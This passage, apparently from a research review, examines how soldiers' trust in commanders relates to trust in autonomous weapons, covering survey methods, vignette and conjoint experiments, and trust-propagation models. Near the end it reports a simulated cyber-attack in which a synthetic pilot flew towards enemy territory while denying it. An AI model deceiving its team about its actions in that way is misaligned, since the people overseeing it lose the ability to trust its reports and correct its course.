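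Comparing a weapon with a battle buddy may also have been a mistake. *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports four other surveys, the largest with 140 respondents. Soldiers expected autonomous weapons to make units more effective but did not see them as battle buddies, teammates or substitutes for human fighters. One soldier quoted in the slides had a simpler standard: "Make sure the thing doesn't kill me". A soldier could therefore prefer a buddy on every item and still trust the drone as a weapon.

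*Soldier Perspectives* also recommends that future surveys separate semi-autonomous from fully autonomous weapons and ask simpler questions about systems soldiers have used. Soldiers evaluated whole weapons, including their batteries, weight and ruggedness, so a low rating may have little to do with the AI.

The Army's questionnaire compares a weapon with a comrade, not a commander. Commanders and operators wore audio recorders at some exercises, but neither paper reports that soldiers rated their trust in those commanders. The published results therefore cannot show whether soldiers who trusted their commander also trusted the drone.

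### Does the same question mean the same thing?

Trust in a weapon and trust in a commander are hard to compare, even with the same questions, because a word like "reliable" means different things for each. A drone is reliable if it finds its target in bad weather, while a reliable captain is one who keeps promises and turns up on time. If soldiers rate the drone 6 and the captain 5, that may be only because they expect more of captains.

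Statisticians call the missing condition measurement invariance. A question has it if people who trust a machine and a person equally give both the same rating, on average. Without it, researchers cannot take a higher rating for one than for the other to mean more trust.

Some questions about trust in a person do not apply to a machine. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023) adapted Mayer and Davis's manager questionnaire to a robot. The researchers replaced references to management, added questions about the robot's camera, microphone and other sensors, and cut the integrity items from six to three. Two of the items they cut concerned justice and fairness, which they considered irrelevant to the robot. The third implied that the robot would share its plans, which it did not do. Integrity scores for managers and robots therefore measure somewhat different things.

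Some respondents mark "This robot is principled" as not applicable when a questionnaire lets them. Without that option, they have to choose a number, and researchers can't distinguish their ratings from those of people who thought the question made sense.

Recent work on human-machine teams tries to address these problems. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) starts from the concern that surveys written for human teams or for automation may miss what is particular to mixed teams. *Trust in the Team as a Function of Trust in Individual Agents* (2025) treats trust in the whole team as something to measure and models it from trust in each member. This approach would suit Wood's proposal that troops should trust a handler and a machine as a pair, because the pair could have its own trust rating.

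*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) used the same two new questionnaires for human and machine partners in three studies with 409 people. Participants rated human partners highest, software that followed fixed rules second, and software that had learned by trial and error lowest. The researchers had predicted this order, so the questionnaires detect differences between partners. But the order doesn't establish that a 5 for a human means the same as a 5 for software. The questionnaires also measure cooperation and the sense of being a team, not trust in a weapon.

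Comparing changes in trust ratings is safer than comparing their levels. For example, a researcher can measure how far the ratings of a drone and the captain each fall after the drone hits the wrong vehicle. The two falls may still not be on quite the same scale, but each is measured between ratings of the same drone or the same captain.

### Measuring what people do

Researchers also measure trust by watching whether people act on what a machine or person tells them. In a typical advice experiment, participants make a judgment, such as whether an aircraft on a screen is friendly or hostile, then see a recommendation and answer again. Researchers count how often people switch to the recommended answer. They count correct and incorrect advice separately to measure automation bias and algorithm aversion independently.

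When the answer is a number, researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose an operator estimates that a vehicle is 400 metres away, software estimates 600, and the operator settles on 500. The operator moved 100 of the 200 metres towards the software's estimate, so the weight given to the advice is 0.5. Someone who ignores the advice scores 0, and someone who adopts it completely scores 1.

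Measuring the weight people give to advice partly avoids the problem that a word such as "trust" may mean different things when applied to people and to machines. A researcher can give two groups identical advice and tell one that it comes from software and the other that it comes from an officer. If the weight is 0.3 for the software and 0.6 for the officer, people relied twice as much on the officer. They may have been deferring to rank, though, so the experiment measures reliance and not necessarily trust.

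Since autonomous weapons do not usually give advice, trust in them is better measured by other behavior that Ficke and colleagues discuss, such as which tasks people hand to a machine and how often they take back manual control. Such measures also reduce social desirability bias, people's tendency to give answers that make them look good. For example, a private may hesitate to write that the captain is careless or that a new drone is frightening.

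Behaviour is also an ambiguous measure of trust. In *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, Brewer, Baker and colleagues (2022) studied a platoon that tested armed robotic vehicles in Colorado in 2020. On a scale from 1 to 7, the vehicles' average trustworthiness rating was 1.6 among their operators and 3.5 among the gunners. Soldiers also did many tasks by hand, despite substantial training with the automation. This could reflect distrust, but the vehicles had technical faults and a speed limit when they drove themselves, so a soldier who trusted the software might still have driven manually to save time.

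The gunners rated the vehicles' autonomous capability only 2.0 on average, even though they had not used the self-driving mode. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the operators may have influenced the gunners' ratings. If so, the ratings were not independent, and a researcher who treated them as independent would overestimate the amount of evidence. Only eight soldiers operated these vehicles or their guns, so the averages are rough either way.

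Soldiers' opinions of equipment can also conflict with their performance. Barth (2026), in *Tactical Behavior Research Laboratory serves as bridge between Soldier and system*, describes a test of eight controllers for remotely operated vehicles in which some soldiers preferred one type but performed better with another. The test did not concern trust, but its result is a good reason to record both what soldiers think of a weapon and how well they work with it.

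Some questions fall between attitude and behaviour. *Soldier Perspectives* asked 22 soldiers how confident an AI would have to be in its identification of a target before they would act on it. They required 70 to 80 percent on average. Such a threshold is more concrete than a trust rating, but soldiers who say they require 80 percent may accept less under fire.

### Why a correlation between the two ratings is not enough

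If a survey finds that soldiers who trust their commander more also tend to trust the drone more, the commander's reputation may have improved their opinion of the drone. But a drone that works well may instead have improved their opinion of the officer who chose it, or something else may have raised both ratings.

General trust is one possible shared cause, since more trusting people may give high ratings to both captains and drones. If general trust has a correlation of 0.6 with each rating, and nothing else connects the ratings, their correlation with each other will be 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. A survey could find this correlation even if no soldier had based an opinion of the drone on the commander.

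McGrath and colleagues' results make this explanation less likely, at least for general trust in people, which they measured with items such as "My tendency to trust others is high". In their first study, general trust had correlations of 0.02, 0.06 and 0.15 with trust in the three AI systems, none of them statistically significant. Even the largest, combined with a correlation of 0.6 between general trust and trust in the commander, would produce a correlation of only 0.09 between trust in the commander and trust in the machine. In their second study, however, general trust correlated significantly (0.26) with trust in the virtual assistant.

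General trust may matter more to soldiers who know almost nothing about a new drone than to these participants, who had just read how well each system worked. Other shared causes are plausible, such as faith in the army as a whole, good morale, or a recent victory that reflected well on both the captain and the equipment.

Similar wording can also make the two ratings more alike. If a soldier rates "I can trust the drone" and, on the next line, "I can trust my commander", the second answer may partly repeat the first. The ratings can also be alike because some people tend to agree with any statement or avoid the ends of every scale.

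Random measurement error usually has the opposite effect and makes a correlation look weaker. A questionnaire's reliability, in the statistical sense, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. Suppose soldiers' actual trust in the commander and in the weapon have a correlation of 0.5, and the two questionnaires have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7. The correlation in the data will be about:

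0.5 × √(0.8 × 0.7) = 0.5 × 0.748 = 0.37

Someone who read 0.37 as the true correlation would underestimate the connection. A researcher who knows the reliabilities can correct for the error by dividing 0.37 by 0.748, which gives about 0.5. McGrath and colleagues found reliabilities of 0.94 or more for the Trust in Automation Scale. With reliabilities that high, error would reduce a correlation of 0.5 only to about 0.47.

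The formula assumes that the errors in the two questionnaires are unrelated, but similar wording can make them correlated. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, they add 0.6 × √(0.2 × 0.3), or about 0.15, to the observed correlation, bringing it to 0.52, slightly above the true value. The survey would show a correlation of about 0.15 even if actual trust in the commander were unrelated to actual trust in the weapon.

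Correcting for measurement error gives a better estimate of how strongly trust in the weapon correlates with trust in the commander, but researchers need an experiment to tell whether one causes the other.

### Vignette experiments

In a vignette experiment, each participant reads a randomly assigned version of a short story. Random assignment spreads trusting and suspicious people roughly evenly across the versions, so a difference in average ratings that is too large to be luck is attributed to the differences between the versions.

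Studies of autonomous weapons have used this method mainly on citizens. *Algorithmic Aversion* (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, 2023) examined how public attitudes respond to concerns about accidents, responsibility for bad outcomes, and the indignity of being killed by a machine. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) varied how much autonomy a military system had and measured Americans' trust in the system's reliability and their interpersonal trust in it. It separately measured how much people blamed the drone operator when a mistake killed civilians.

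Neither design is meant to show whether trust in a commander affects trust in a weapon, but a two-by-two experiment could. The following example and its numbers are invented.

Four hundred soldiers read about a commander who is about to launch an autonomous drone near a village. Half read that in earlier artillery operations the commander always followed the rules on civilians and reported every mistake, and the other half read that the commander broke the rules and hid mistakes. Within each group, half read that the drone attacked the right target in 98 of 100 tests, and the rest read that it did in 80. This makes four versions, with 100 soldiers reading each. The commander's record concerns artillery, so it contains no direct information about the drone.

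Everyone then rates both the weapon and the commander from 1 (no trust) to 7 (complete trust):

| Commander's record | Weapon's record | Trust in weapon (invented) | Trust in commander (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| Good | Poor | 3.4 | 5.7 |
| Poor | Good | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| Poor | Poor | 3.0 | 2.7 |

Trust in the weapon gives three results:

- **Main effect of the weapon's record.** Trust averages (5.8 + 5.0) ÷ 2 = 5.4 for the good weapon and (3.4 + 3.0) ÷ 2 = 3.2 for the poor one. The effect is 2.2 points.
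- **Main effect of the commander's record.** Trust averages (5.8 + 3.4) ÷ 2 = 4.6 under the good commander and (5.0 + 3.0) ÷ 2 = 4.0 under the poor one. The effect is 0.6 points. This is the spillover of information about the commander onto ratings of the weapon.
- **Interaction.** A good commander adds 5.8 − 5.0 = 0.8 points if the weapon is good but only 3.4 − 3.0 = 0.4 if it is poor. The interaction is the difference, 0.4 points.

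The commander's record therefore affects trust in the weapon about a quarter as much as the weapon's own record does. By the same calculation, the commander's record changes trust in the commander by 3.0 points and the weapon's record changes it by 0.4 points, with no interaction between the two.

The sample is large enough to detect the spillover but not the interaction. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, the 95 percent confidence interval for the spillover runs from about 0.3 to 0.9. For the interaction it runs from about −0.2 to 1.0, so the good commander may not raise trust in the good weapon more than in the bad one. Halving the width of that interval would take four times as many soldiers.

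Soldiers' trust in a commander may spill over into their ratings of the drone for several reasons. They may reasonably infer that a careful officer would have checked the drone. They may like the officer and therefore like everything about the operation. Or they may be rating how well the officer will use the drone, although the question is about the drone itself. The researcher could add a version in which headquarters assigned the drone and the commander had no say. If the spillover disappeared, the first explanation would seem most likely.

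An average can also hide opposite reactions. Purdue University's *New Paper on Individual Trust Bias Published in Human Factors* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Chung and Yang asked people to rate one artificial teammate in the presence of another. Some people's ratings of the two moved closer together, fewer people's moved further apart, and some people showed no bias.

If people treat commanders and weapons in the same way, an average spillover of 0.6 points could mean that 60 percent of soldiers raised their rating by 1.4 points, 20 percent left it unchanged and 20 percent lowered it by 1.2. The two-by-two experiment could not reveal this variation because each soldier sees only one version, and soldiers would each have to rate several.

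### Conjoint experiments

A conjoint experiment varies many features at once and usually gives each participant several combinations to judge. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) used one with senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The officers imagined a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology against an enemy of similar strength. They rated nine randomly generated profiles of the technology from 1 ("strong distrust") to 5 ("strong trust").

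Each profile had nine features:

- whether the technology worked on the ground, in the air or in space
- its purpose, such as strikes or intelligence collection
- its precision
- its autonomy
- the number of civilian casualties
- the number of friendly troops saved
- its contribution to the mission
- whether domestic rules, international rules or none governed it
- which other country used it

Lushenko measured the effect of each feature by comparing the average ratings of profiles that differed in it. The computer chose all the other features at random, so their effects balanced out. The difference in average ratings is called the average marginal component effect. For example, increasing precision from its lowest to its highest level raised trust by 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, a little under half a step on the original five-point scale.

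The method gets a lot of information from officers, who are hard to recruit. It also makes it harder for them to guess which answer would look good, because the profiles differ in many ways at once. Lushenko showed officers one profile twice, before and after the other nine, and 87 percent of the answers matched. The repeat helps check for measurement error, although some officers may have remembered their first answer.

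Random profiles can be strange, such as Lushenko's example of AI that merely relays communications but causes civilian casualties. The wording can also be read in different ways. Lushenko wanted to know what makes officers trust AI in strategic decisions, but an officer who read about a new technology that carries out strikes may have pictured a drone.

None of the nine features describes the commander. The autonomy feature indicates whether humans keep some control, but not whether the person in control is careful or honest. A researcher could add the commander's record as a tenth feature and ask officers to also rate the commander after each profile. With enough officers, this would measure the same spillover as the two-by-two experiment and show whether it is larger for strikes than for reconnaissance, or larger for weapons that nobody can recall.

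## How trust passes between commanders, teammates and machines

Soldiers rarely judge a machine entirely by themselves. They hear what the sergeant thinks of it, and they notice if the crew that runs it looks nervous. Trust propagation occurs when one person's trust in a machine changes another person's.

In several experiments, participants reported how much they trusted both a machine and the humans who worked with it. Those humans were mostly students, friends or strangers of equal rank, so the results may not apply to commanders.

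### A robotic vehicle breaks down

In a 2022 experiment sponsored by the US Army Research Laboratory, 22 teams of three carried out reconnaissance missions with robotic combat vehicles in a Minecraft world. Two players, Blue 1 and Blue 2, each controlled a vehicle. A third, Blue 6, coordinated them and reported to a mission commander.

Blue 6 was a participant who got the coordinator's role by chance, not the commander, even though American Army units traditionally give their commander the call sign "6". An experimenter played the mission commander, whom the researchers treated as outside the team, and nobody rated that commander.

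Two experimenters secretly performed the vehicles' "autonomous" functions, such as alerting a player to possible infantry and zooming in on it. Most participants were university students, and only two reported any military experience.

Each team played six phases of 12 to 16 minutes. After each phase, Blue 1 and Blue 2 rated four statements on a seven-point scale: that they could rely on their vehicle, on each other, on Blue 6 and on the team. Averaging the published results for the two roles, 44 people in all, gives these scores:

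| Phase | Vehicle | Peer | Blue 6 | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 | 6.2 | 6.3 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 3 (one vehicle immobilised) | 5.3 | 6.3 | 6.4 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 5.9 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 6.3 | 6.5 | 6.4 | 6.5 |
| 6 (one vehicle nearly blind) | 6.1 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 6.7 |

When a vehicle broke down in phase 3, trust in the vehicles fell by one point and did not recover until phase 5. Trust in Blue 6, the peer and the team hardly changed, so people can evidently lose trust in a machine without losing trust in the humans around it.

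But Blue 6 had not chosen the vehicle or ordered anyone to depend on it. A platoon leader who sends soldiers forward behind a vehicle that then breaks down might lose more of their trust. The experimenters also did not vary how trustworthy Blue 6 was, so the results cannot show whether losing trust in a human lowers trust in a machine.

One statistic suggests that the people who trusted Blue 6 most also trusted their vehicle most, which the averages do not show. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely people's answers to a set of questions go together, was 0.93 for the trust questions. If that figure covers only the four questions within a phase, the average correlation between any two of them was about 0.76. People's general tendency to trust, or the nearly identical wording of the questions, could produce such a correlation even if no trust spread between Blue 6 and the vehicle.

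Oddly, the breakdown mainly reduced trust among people whose own vehicle still worked. In 18 of the 22 teams, Blue 2's vehicle broke down. Yet Blue 1's trust in their own vehicle fell from 6.1 to 5.0, while Blue 2's fell from 6.5 to 5.6, and only Blue 1's drop was statistically clear. The researchers suggest that Blue 1 may have thought less of the working vehicle because it had to go out of its way to help the broken one.

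Another possibility is that Blue 1 saw one vehicle fail and began to doubt the other. Purdue University's summary of Chung and Yang's experiment calls this "system-wide trust", in which people treat several machines as parts of one system. Under "component-specific trust", they judge each machine separately. Researchers call the same problem the "pull-down effect", and PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* describes research on it among military pilots. The sample was small, and Lyons, one of the researchers, wants others to repeat the work before anyone relies on it.

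### The trust inference and propagation model

Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *TIP*, set out a mathematical model of how trust in a machine spreads between people. They distinguish direct experience, which people get by using a machine themselves, from indirect experience, which they get through someone else.

Suppose two operators, Anna and Ben, work with two drones, A and B. The model keeps two running totals of Anna's experiences with drone A, α for the good ones and β for the bad ones. Her expected trust in the drone, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), is α ÷ (α + β). If α is 6 and β is 4, it is 0.6. The trust she reports varies randomly around this value, and varies less as the totals grow.

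When Anna uses drone A herself in session k, the totals change as follows:

αₖ = αₖ₋₁ + s × pₖ

βₖ = βₖ₋₁ + f × p̄ₖ

pₖ measures the drone's success in the session and p̄ₖ measures its failure. The numbers s and f are how strongly Anna responds to success and failure, and they can differ. Suppose the drone gets nine of ten decisions right, s is 2 and f is 3. Then α rises from 6 to 7.8, β rises from 4 to 4.3, and Anna's expected trust rises from 0.60 to 0.64.

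If Ben uses drone A instead, he tells Anna how much he trusts it. She compares his trust with her own earlier trust:

αₖ = αₖ₋₁ + ŝ × tₖ(Anna, Ben) × [tₖ(Ben, A) − tₖ₋₁(Anna, A)]⁺

βₖ = βₖ₋₁ + f̂ × tₖ(Anna, Ben) × [tₖ₋₁(Anna, A) − tₖ(Ben, A)]⁺

t(Anna, Ben) is Anna's trust in Ben, and t(Ben, A) is Ben's trust in drone A. The plus sign means that a negative difference counts as zero, so if Ben trusts the drone more than Anna does, only her good total grows, and if he trusts it less, only her bad total grows. The numbers ŝ and f̂ describe how strongly she responds to good and bad reports.

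The less Anna trusts Ben, the less his report changes her trust in the drone. Suppose her trust in the drone is 0.6, Ben reports trust of 0.9, her trust in him is 0.8 and ŝ is 5. Her good total then grows by 5 × 0.8 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 1.2, from 6 to 7.2. Her bad total stays at 4, so her expected trust in the drone becomes 7.2 ÷ 11.2, or 0.64.

With f̂ also at 5, these invented numbers give four possible results:

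| Anna's trust in Ben | Ben reports 0.9 | Ben reports 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

The more Anna trusts Ben, the further her opinion of the drone moves towards his, whether his is good or bad. If he already agrees with her, her opinion stays the same, however much she trusts him. If the model is right, a platoon will trust its new drones less under a well-loved captain who privately thinks they are junk, and lets it show, than under a captain nobody listens to.

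Experience also makes people harder to influence. If Anna had started with totals of 60 and 40 instead of 6 and 4, Ben's good report would have raised her trust only from 0.600 to 0.605. Another person's opinion should therefore matter most when a weapon is new.

The model simplifies a lot. It treats trust as a single number, so it cannot represent Anna trusting the drone's aim but doubting its ability to recognise friendly troops. It also assumes that teammates report their trust truthfully. If Anna completely distrusts Ben, she ignores him, whereas a real person might suspect a trick and conclude the opposite of what he said.

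### Fifteen pairs and two drones

Guo and colleagues tested the model on 30 people in 15 pairs. Each pair played 15 sessions, with drones randomly assigned in each session. Participants saw ten locations per session and had three seconds at each to click "Danger" or "Clear". The drones highlighted possible threats, one with 90 percent accuracy and the other with 60 percent.

After each session, participants rated the drone they had just used and sent that rating to their partner. They then rated the partner's drone and the partner. The design therefore repeatedly measures each participant's trust in one person and two machines.

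The model's typical error (the root-mean-square difference between predicted and reported trust) was 0.057 for the better drone and 0.082 for the worse one. A version that used only direct experience had errors of 0.085 and 0.107. Including the partner's reports reduced the error by about a third for the better drone and a quarter for the worse one. The model was less accurate for people whose trust swung up and down.

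This is good evidence that people took account of their partner's rating, but not that the equations describe how they did so. Guo and colleagues measured the errors on the same ratings they used to fit both versions. The full model has six adjustable numbers for each person and drone, two more than the simpler version, and extra numbers nearly always improve the fit. Predicting later sessions from earlier ones would have been a harder test.

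The comparison also doesn't isolate trust in the partner, the part that matters most here, because the simpler version drops the partner's report as well. A test of whether that trust matters would compare the full model with a version in which everyone gives their partner's reports the same weight.

The procedure may have encouraged propagation too. Participants received a number from their partner before giving their own for the same drone, so some may have used the partner's number as a starting point. They also shared a bonus based on how well the pair did, which gave them little reason to mislead each other.

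### Friends and strangers

*TIP*'s equations imply that people should be influenced more by a partner they trust more. *Trust Propagation in Multi-Operator Multi-Autonomy (MOMA) Teams* (2025) partly tests this. It used a similar task, again with 15 sessions and two drones of different reliability, but some of its 64 participants worked with a friend and others with a stranger.

Friends trusted each other much more than strangers did. Trust in the drones spread in both kinds of pair, and the amount did not differ significantly between them, although the researchers had expected friendship to make a difference.

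If friends trusted each other at 0.9 and strangers at 0.6, the model would, all else being equal, give a friend's report 1.5 times the weight of a stranger's. The experiment found no clear sign of such an effect. This suggests that extra trust in a person does not automatically lead to extra trust in a machine that person uses, or even to extra attention to their opinion of it.

One explanation is that people trust their friends for reasons unrelated to drones. Someone may trust a friend to keep a secret or repay a loan without thinking the friend is better than a stranger at noticing a drone's mistakes. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, friendship is good evidence of a person's benevolence but not of their ability to judge a drone. A stranger who has just spent a session with the drone knows as much about it as a friend who has done the same.

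The sample may also have been too small. Sixty-four people make 32 pairs, and if half the pairs were friends, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation. It could easily have missed a moderate effect of friendship, so the result doesn't show that friends and strangers influence each other equally.

Another pair of studies found that trust in the human does matter. *You, Me, and the AI* (2025) reports an online experiment with people who had work experience. In its second study, participants could earn rewards and interacted with an AI with a physical body. In both, a human teammate's trust in the AI strongly predicted the participant's own. The connection disappeared when participants saw the teammate as less trustworthy.

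These findings are compatible if people need only a minimum of trust in someone to take their opinion seriously. A stranger in a laboratory with no apparent reason to lie may already be above that minimum, so being a friend adds little. People ignore someone who seems incompetent or dishonest because that person is below it. In *TIP*'s equations, each additional bit of trust in a person instead adds equally to that person's influence. An experiment with teammates at many levels of trustworthiness could decide between the two accounts.

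Trust in a commander might matter mainly when it is very low. A respected captain and a merely acceptable one could influence soldiers' opinion of a drone about equally, while soldiers would dismiss whatever a captain they despise says about it. This is speculation based on studies of civilians. If it is correct, a survey that compared only good and average commanders could miss the effect.

### How distrust spreads

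Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the processes of trust and distrust contagion in Human–AI Teams*, interviewed 36 people who had worked in teams of three with an AI teammate. Participants described how a human or AI teammate who seemed trustworthy could help spread either trust or distrust of another AI. This fits the idea that a trusted person amplifies an opinion, whether favorable or unfavorable.

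Duan and many of the same researchers then ran an experiment with 40 people in linked teams. Each team of two humans and one AI flew simulated reconnaissance missions with a remotely piloted aircraft. Distrust of the AI spread more easily than trust, both within teams and between them. People within a team formed their opinions of the AI by working with it, but between teams they were more easily swayed by hearing others speak badly of it. Participants also favoured their own team when deciding how far to trust the person who spread the opinion.

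*TIP* can represent this difference if f̂ is larger than ŝ. With f̂ at 10 instead of 5, Ben's bad report would lower Anna's trust from 0.60 to 0.48, while an equally surprising good report would raise it only to 0.64. A rumour about a drone that attacked its own side could therefore lower trust more than a similarly strong endorsement would raise it, especially among troops who have never used the drone.

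The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by an American expert committee, also says that reputation and gossip are likely to affect trust, perhaps more as AI systems become more autonomous in particular roles. Gossip differs from the exchange of ratings in *TIP* because a soldier who hears that "everyone in B Company hates it" does not know how many of the company's soldiers have used the drone, or whether they are all repeating one person's story.

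Teammates can talk to each other and still end up trusting a machine to different degrees. Guo and colleagues prove that trust in their model stabilizes after repeated direct and indirect experience. Renata and Lee's *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams* presents a different model, which includes conversations, turn-taking and each person's experience with the machine. In that model, teammates' trust levels did not end up close together, which was consistent with data from human participants. Small early events could lead people to different levels of trust.

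Renata and Lee write about long missions, such as deep-space exploration, and point out that most experiments last hours or days. A deployment that lasts months may be more like one of those missions than like a laboratory session. Two platoons with identical drones could then form opposite opinions of them because of what happened in the first week and what people said about it.

### Crews and teams under pressure

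The live-fire trials at Fort Carson, Colorado, provide a little evidence from soldiers who controlled armed robotic vehicles from inside a separate, crewed vehicle. Their ratings are at least consistent with Brewer and colleagues' suggestion that the operators influenced the gunners' opinion of the self-driving.

The gunners rated the vehicles' overall trustworthiness almost two points higher than the operators did, so serving together had not brought their opinions close. But on autonomous capability the gap was only about half a point. Gunners could judge much of the vehicle from their own experience, but for self-driving they relied mostly on what the operators told them. *TIP* would predict that the gunners' opinions would follow the operators' more closely on self-driving. But with so few soldiers and such widely scattered answers, the pattern could easily be due to chance, or the gunners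 may have seen for themselves that the self-driving had problems.

Trust in the cameras and other systems that showed crews their surroundings also differed by role. On a scale from 0 to 100, operators of the robotic vehicles rated it at 26 and gunners at 51. Technical problems with the displays probably made people wary.

Despite this low trust, three of the four crews shot well, scoring at least 600 out of a possible 700 across seven engagements. The fourth, the least experienced, scored 299 because it was slow to identify and destroy targets. Soldiers can evidently do well with equipment they distrust, perhaps because they do more of the work by hand. The questionnaires were about the equipment, so they do not show whether a crew that trusted its leader was more willing to trust its vehicle.

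*Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a 2019 conference paper by McNeese, Demir and colleagues, describes an experiment that measured trust in both humans and a machine. In it, 22 teams photographed targets from a simulated aircraft. Each team had a human navigator, a human photographer and a "synthetic" pilot, which was really a trained experimenter using a limited vocabulary. The teams flew ten missions over two long sessions, a week or two apart, while the experimenters introduced failures.

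After each session, participants answered 25 questions adapted from Mayer and colleagues. They trusted the human teammate more than the pilot. For example, when rating their willingness to hand over a critical task they could not monitor, they gave the human 3.6 and the pilot 2.7 on a five-point scale.

The researchers also grouped 20 of the teams by performance. Members of low-performing teams wished more strongly for a good way to monitor their human teammate than members of high-performing teams did (4.0 compared with 2.5). They were also less willing than members of medium-performing teams to tell the pilot about their own mistakes (3.3 compared with 4.4). McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *Trust and Team Performance in Human–Autonomy Teaming*, report the same overall pattern, with poorly performing teams having less trust in both human and machine teammates.

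Poor performance could explain this without trust spreading between humans and machines, since members of a team that keeps missing its targets have reason to doubt everyone, including the pilot. Low trust could also have caused the poor performance, for instance if people hid mistakes from each other. McNeese and colleagues leave open which caused the other.

The results are also weaker than a short summary suggests, because trust averaged over all 25 questions did not differ significantly between the performance groups. Significant differences appeared only on particular questions. For the pilot, low- and medium-performing teams differed significantly, and high-performing teams fell between them.

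Trust in the pilot fell from 4.1 after the first session to 3.5 after the second, across all levels of performance. Part of the fall may be due to a cyber-attack that the experimenters simulated in the last ten minutes of the final mission, in which the pilot flew towards enemy territory while denying it. Participants answered the second questionnaire soon afterwards. An aircraft that seems to lie about its destination gives people a different reason for distrust from a vehicle that gets stuck. If someone had vouched for the pilot, the team's trust in its human members might also suffer.

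### Do the findings apply to commanders?

Unlike a friend, a fellow operator or Blue 6, a commander has power over the person whose trust the researchers measure. Some studies of ordinary workplaces involve this kind of power, though not weapons.

*An empirical investigation of trust in AI in a Chinese petrochemical enterprise* found that employees trusted AI more when top management was committed to it, when their leaders were more authoritarian, and when they trusted the person who promoted it. The researchers suggest that people who cannot understand the AI may rely on their trust in its promoter instead. But the links with management commitment and trust in the promoter were stronger among employees who felt confident about using AI, so this explanation is incomplete.

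In *How do employees form initial trust in artificial intelligence*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe an experiment with 426 people on trust in an AI system for human resources. They conclude that leaders help employees form initial trust when the system is hard to explain. The employees' situation resembles a soldier's first encounter with an autonomous drone, although a bad decision about a target is much more frightening than one about a promotion.

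At the petrochemical company, the people in charge were promoting the AI, so the survey cannot separate the effect of trust in a leader from the effect of the leader's favourable opinion. *TIP* predicts that the two combine, so a warning from a trusted leader should lower trust in a machine. The warning should lower trust less if soldiers simply feel good about anything connected with a commander they like. An experiment could test this by varying the commander's trustworthiness separately from whether the commander recommends the drone or warns against it.

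Control over the machine may also affect whether trust passes to it. In *Relationship Between Trust in the Artificial Intelligence Creator*, Saffarizadeh, Keil and Maruping (2024) ran four experiments on whether trust in an AI's creator carries over to the AI, examining how far the creator and the user can each steer it and how autonomous it is. A commander does not create a drone but can steer it by setting its search area and targets. Trust in the commander should matter more for a drone that follows those settings closely than for one that interprets them freely.

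A commander often knows about test results, accidents and faults that soldiers never hear about, so the commander's opinion could be worth more than a friend's. But the commander also has reasons to hide doubts, because frightened soldiers may not advance. *TIP* assumes that reports are truthful, which is hard to defend when the commander has such reasons.

Suppose a commander privately trusts a drone at 0.4 but tells the platoon 0.9. A soldier whose own trust is 0.6, and who trusts the commander at 0.8, would move up to 0.64 in the earlier example. An honest report would have moved the soldier down to about 0.56. The more the soldiers trust this commander, the more the false report misleads them. If they know that commanders always praise new equipment, they should give the praise almost no weight and watch what the commander does instead, such as where the command post goes when the drones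 are flying.

A commander speaks to many people at once, and they then speak to each other. If the captain reports trust of 0.9 in the drone and the sergeant repeats it, the model counts the sergeant's report as new evidence. A soldier who trusts both equally would move from 0.60 to 0.64 and then to 0.67, even though only one of them has formed an opinion of the drone. The pairs in *TIP* and in the friends-and-strangers experiment could not have this problem, since each participant had only one human source.

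Unlike a friend who recommends a drone, a commander may also order soldiers to use it. Researchers who watch the soldiers' behaviour could then mistake obedience for trust passed on by the commander. Soldiers may also repeat the commander's view in a questionnaire if they doubt that their answers are anonymous. The petrochemical researchers attribute the link with authoritarian leadership partly to subordinates keeping their ideas in line with their leader's.

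Trust in a machine can also affect trust in the superior who uses it. In an online experiment with 1,011 people who played subordinates, researchers varied whether a business leader's adviser was a human or an AI, and reported that aversion to algorithms carried over to trust in the leader. A vehicle breakdown had no comparable effect on trust in Blue 6, but Blue 6 had not chosen to depend on the vehicle. A commander who chooses an autonomous weapon for an attack is more like the business leader.

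Commanders also affect the experience that soldiers think of as their own. A careful commander may use a drone only in open country and good weather, where it works well. The soldiers then see it succeed repeatedly, and *TIP* would count each success as direct experience of the drone. Much of that success is due to the commander's choices, and the soldiers may discover this only when a less careful commander takes over and sends the same drone into a town.

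## Whether human command makes people trust the weapon more

Most studies of this question compare a weapon under human control with one that acts alone, and they leave the human anonymous. They can therefore show whether people trust a weapon more when somebody controls it, but not how much that trust depends on who the person is.

### Officers at two American war colleges

The most detailed military evidence comes from Lushenko's conjoint experiment of October 2023, in which senior officers rated their trust in randomly generated profiles of a new AI technology. Nearly a hundred officers gave more than eight hundred ratings, according to Lushenko's summary for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. The sample is not representative because it includes only officers Lushenko could reach, but the American forces will choose future generals and admirals from this group.

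Each profile gave the technology one of three levels of autonomy. A human operated it manually, a human and the machine shared control, or the machine acted by itself. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust averaged 0.68 with shared control and 0.59 with full autonomy. Those averages are about 3.7 and 3.4 on the officers' five-point scale. Both are above the midpoint of 3, so the officers leaned slightly towards trust even when no human was in control.

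Officers preferred a human and a machine together to either one alone, and they ranked manual operation above the machine alone. Their trust therefore did not simply increase with the amount of human control. They may have thought that a human doing everything by hand would be slow or make mistakes.

The experiment also shows how autonomy compares with other things that officers care about:

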